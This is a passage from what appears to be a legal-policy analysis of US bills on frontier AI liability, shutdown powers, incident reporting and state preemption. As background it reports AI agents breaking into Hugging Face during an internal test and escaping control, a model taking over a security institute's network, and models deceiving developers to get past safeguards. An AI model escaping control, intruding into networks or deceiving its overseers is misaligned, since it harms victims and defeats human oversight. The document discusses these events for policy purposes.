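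A shutdown power has a different weakness, because it can be used only after somebody notices the problem. A week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An order to shut them down then would have come too late to prevent that attack, though it might have prevented the next one.

Some members of Congress support both liability and regulation. Hawley backs a testing bill and three liability bills, and Lori Trahan has sponsored an auditing bill and the CLAIM Act draft.

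### The federal proposals

Hawley's testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. He introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in order to deploy them, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

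Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model already in use, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to stop their systems. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. The secretary could issue an order if a model evaded shutdown, escaped control, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Penalties could reach $20 million a day. Solender reported that Lieu was still promoting the bill in September.

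The most detailed plan is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in early June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed outside organization to check them. The industry group NetChoice worried that the audits could expose trade secrets.

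On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers of duties. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Those with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and those with at least $10 billion would need continuous outside assessment.

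The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The power would cover internal tests like OpenAI's, but the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means that one incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have met that threshold, but the AI Kill Switch Act could have applied because the agents had escaped control.

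On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced another plan from members of both parties (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Two other bills deal specifically with agents. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would give people the right to have an agent shop, bank or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, which summarizes a June draft, these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep real-time records and act with ordinary care toward their users. Those duties would not help the hospital, which isn't a user. The draft only asks the commission to develop proposals for preventing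 harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. The right of access could still affect hacking cases, because it would help settle when an agent acting for a customer has permission to enter a website.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write security standards for AI agents within a year. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. They would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply.

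### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the bill would have imposed a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could have challenged that decision in federal court.

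A plaintiff in a negligence suit must first prove that the defendant owed a "duty of care", but the senators seem to have meant a regulatory duty. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported three days later that the proposal would have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test developers' products and ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Neither report mentions lawsuits by victims. If the final bill didn't mention them either, courts would have to decide whether a federal duty enforced by officials also sets the standard in a private suit.

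The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) would have to wait for the lame-duck session afterward (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360.

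President Trump is a further obstacle, since he said in September that existing powers were adequate. The House has also been slow. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). All of the bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so they are now mainly useful as drafts for the next one.

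### Whether following the rules protects a company

Under ordinary tort law, obeying a safety regulation is evidence that a company was careful, but not proof. Regulations usually set a minimum, and a jury can find that a reasonable company would have done more. The laboratory in the debt-collection example could therefore be found negligent if its agent shut down the hospital's computers, even if it had passed every federal audit.

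The AI LEAD Act adopts this rule. A court may consider whether a system met an applicable safety statute or regulation, but the developer can still be held liable if it did. The provision covers claims about careless design and poor warnings. The Senate text has no similar provision for strict liability claims, which makes sense because a developer's care is no defense to them.

Compliance with a rule is good evidence of care only for the risks that the rule addresses. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act would examine catastrophic risk, and a network outage at one hospital would normally be far too small to qualify. A jury could therefore learn little from a favorable assessment about whether the laboratory had done enough to prevent ordinary break-ins. A standard from NIST on limiting and logging agents' actions would be more relevant, even if it were voluntary.

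Companies would prefer a safe harbor like the one in the RISE Act. Ohio created a safe harbor for data breaches in 2018. A business there has a defense to tort claims that its poor security caused a breach if it maintains a cybersecurity program based on a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Under a safe harbor, a company knows what to do and has a strong reason to do it. Small companies would benefit most, since they can least afford to argue before a jury that they acted reasonably.

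A safe harbor could keep protecting companies after its standard has fallen behind the technology. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write its standards for agents. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months, and Astra took over the AI Security Institute's network in every attempt. A safe harbor based on last year's standard could protect a company that knew its new model could defeat every required safeguard. Congress could prevent the worst cases by denying protection to a company that knew of a danger the standard didn't cover. It could also give the safe harbor an expiration date, so that NIST would have to renew the standard.

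Compliance is a much stronger defense against criminal charges, even without a special rule, because an engineer who followed a current federal standard and honestly believed it was adequate has hardly made a gross departure from ordinary care.

### Whether breaking the rules proves fault

In most states, violating a safety law can establish carelessness by itself. New York's highest court applied this rule in 1920 to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required. The rule saves the plaintiff from arguing about what a reasonable person would have done, but the violation must still have caused the harm. In California, a violation only creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

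The law must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner ignored an order to keep sheep in pens, and a storm washed them overboard. The sheep's owner lost because the purpose of the pens was to stop disease from spreading. An AI developer that filed an incident report late would often have a similar defense. The report would have informed officials, but filing it late did not give the agent access to the hospital's network. The hospital would have a much better case if the developer had broken a rule requiring it to isolate dangerous tests.

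The AI LEAD Act would go further than California law. If a system did not comply with an applicable safety law, a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. The claimant would still need to prove that the defect caused the harm. But the provision refers to a "product safety statute" or regulation, and a developer would argue that a law requiring it to publish reports and hire auditors isn't one.

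The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with frameworks that they write themselves, so company lawyers would recommend vague promises. A developer that promised to read its test logs every hour would violate federal law if it didn't, while one that promised "appropriate monitoring" might not, even if it read them only once a week. The minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set could limit this problem if they were specific.

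Private plaintiffs might be able to base a lawsuit on such a violation, even though the bill's July summary gives enforcement to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general. In 2013 California's supreme court allowed a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law over a federal banking law that private people could no longer enforce directly. Plaintiffs usually can't recover damages this way, but they can ask a court to order the company to obey the law. Congress could add a sentence to the bill that either prevents such suits or clearly allows them.

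### Whether courts could use incident reports

A company's incident report may be used as evidence against it in a liability suit, because a company's own statements are generally admissible when the other side offers them. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. The earlier Great American AI Act draft set reporting deadlines of 15 days for incidents and 24 hours for imminent risks, according to Roll Call.

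Developers' reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who opted to receive them. The AI Agent Accountability Act would let state attorneys general sue the same companies. If Congress passed both bills, a developer that lost control of an AI system would have to report it to state attorneys general who could then sue over it. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not address whether the reports could be used as evidence.

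Congress has faced this question in other industries. Since 1910, federal law has required railroads to report accidents and barred the use of those reports in damages suits over the same accidents. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a closer parallel. It keeps the required reports out of court, along with documents that a company creates solely to prepare them, but victims can still demand the company's other records.

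There is some evidence that protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports. In 2001 Denmark allowed air traffic controllers to report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment, and the number of reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900. Those controllers were individuals who feared for their jobs, so the effect on a company might be smaller. The FRONTIER Act would also penalize failure to report, by up to $1 million per violation per day. With penalties that large, a developer would probably report a serious incident whether or not the report was protected. Its lawyers would have more influence over how much it admitted about the cause, which is the information that would help other laboratories most.

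Victims would lose fairly little from protecting the report if they could still obtain the alerts, messages and logs behind it, so the 2022 law is a good model. Congress could refuse protection for late or false reports and state that criminal investigators may still use the reports to find other evidence. It would also need to consider voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's technical report, because if the law protected only confidential reports to the government, the next company might file one and publish nothing.

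Compulsory reports raise a constitutional question for individuals. A corporation has no right against self-incrimination, so it can't refuse to report on that ground, but an engineer who faces prison under the new law does have that right. If the engineer invoked it, the company would have to write its report without help from the person who knew most about what had happened.

For many victims, hearing of the report at all matters more than whether a court would admit it. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no duty to tell an organization that an agent has entered its computers. Without such a duty, the government could know whose agent attacked the hospital while the hospital was still trying to find out. The simplest way to connect regulation with liability would be to require developers to notify victims as well as officials.

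### Preemption and state tort claims

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law when Congress expressly provides for it or when the two conflict. Most of the current proposals would not preempt ordinary tort claims, though some are clearer about this than others.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What happens to state tort claims | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Only those that conflict with it; states may add stronger protections | They survive | Introduced September 29, 2025 |
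| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years | They survive, including product liability claims | Released June 4, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July version | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | They probably survive as generally applicable law | Introduced July 23, 2026; updated summary November 19 |
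| AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, June draft | Only those inconsistent with it | They survive unless inconsistent | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Laws on certain risks from AI models | Unclear | Talks stalled by September 29, 2026 |

Of the bills, the AI LEAD Act leaves the most room for state law. Its ban on unfair contract terms refers to liability under "applicable State law", which confirms that the drafters expected state claims to continue. The bill would generally require a court to dismiss an operator when the developer is present and able to pay. This rule would not conflict with state negligence law, because it applies only to a "liability action", which the bill defines as a suit under its own provisions. The hospital could therefore lose its federal claim against the debt-collection firm and still sue the firm for negligence under state law.

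The Great American AI Act draft would displace more state law. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* places this ban in Section 121 of the draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that states could still enforce their general laws and regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, and that victims could still bring common-law claims, such as those over defective products. The White House also wants to keep states out of AI development, which it regards as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would also let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to consumers.

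The boundary between development and deployment matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. A state statute requiring laboratories to isolate such tests would regulate development, so the draft would block it. A jury could still find OpenAI negligent for failing to isolate its test, because negligence is common law. California's suit against OpenAI should also survive, since the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. OpenAI could argue that a court order on how it runs its tests would amount to regulating development. That argument has some force against a detailed order, but very little against a claim for damages.

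The draft would be more likely to preempt new liability statutes than old tort rules. If a state passed the ARCH Act, for example, its strict liability for frontier developers would be neither common law nor a generally applicable law. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1959 that damages can regulate conduct as effectively as a direct command, so a developer would have a good argument that the draft preempts the parts of the ARCH Act on development and training. The part on model release might survive, because the draft preserves state laws on distribution. A state that wanted strict liability for a break-in during an internal test would have to wait three years or hope that its courts adopted the rule.

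The FRONTIER Act is narrower in this respect. Its July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, which leaves room for a strict liability statute. But the summary lists no expiration date for this bar. It says the bill preserves "generally applicable laws" but, unlike the explanation of the earlier draft, does not mention the common law. Negligence and product liability law are generally applicable, so they should survive, though a sentence expressly preserving them would save victims from having to argue the point.

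Even if a statute expressly preserves state lawsuits, federal rules may still block some of them. In the 1980s federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices such as automatic seat belts. Alexis Geier was injured in a Honda without an airbag and sued. The federal statute provided that obeying a safety standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability, but in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the government had deliberately given carmakers a choice, and that a jury verdict requiring airbags would take it away. An AI developer could make the same argument if the Commerce Department deliberately allowed several ways to contain agents and a plaintiff claimed that only one of them was reasonable.

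Courts don't always read federal safety rules this way. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Karen Silkwood's estate seek punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though Congress had reserved nuclear safety regulation for the federal government. The Court found no sign that Congress had meant to leave injured people without a remedy. The AI bills are closer to that case so far, because none of the published summaries describes a federal policy choice that lawsuits would interfere with, but that could change once officials write detailed rules.

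### The state statutes at stake

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Both laws leave enforcement to state officials, and neither gives the victim of a break-in a new claim for damages.

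Trahan's office describes the Great American AI Act draft as "federalizing" these laws, meaning it would turn their main requirements into national ones that state attorneys general could still enforce. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could preempt all three. Two other California laws, one on training data summaries and one on watermarks for AI-generated content, would lose some or all of their force.

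Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, he and Trahan answer that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. LawAI calls the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argues that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

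If Congress displaced the three state laws, someone suing over a break-in would mainly lose evidence. A published framework shows what a developer promised, and an incident report may show what it knew. If the federal replacement required the same documents, plaintiffs would lose nothing, and those in a state without such a law, such as Ohio, would be better off. Plaintiffs would be worse off if the federal rules were poorly funded or enforced. The draft partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce them. But the federal center that would run the system would lose its authority after three years, just as the bar on state laws expired. If Congress did nothing by then, state rules would apply again, and legislatures would have had three fewer years of practice in writing them.

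California's law barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy helps plaintiffs more than any of the disclosure laws. It doesn't seem to regulate development, because it limits what a defendant can argue after harm has occurred, not how anyone builds a model. But a developer might argue that it does, because it applies to people who develop, modify or use AI. Congress could remove the doubt by listing rules about civil defenses among the state laws it preserves.

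State criminal laws would be harder to classify. The Great American AI Act draft would probably let a state make it a crime to run an agent recklessly, since that concerns use. A state crime of building an agent without adequate safeguards would regulate development, so the draft would probably block it for three years. Hawley and Murphy's bill covers both operators and developers, and neither published summary of it mentions preemption. If Congress passed the bill without overriding state criminal laws, one break-in could lead to both federal and state prosecutions, because the constitutional rule against double jeopardy does not stop separate governments from each bringing charges.
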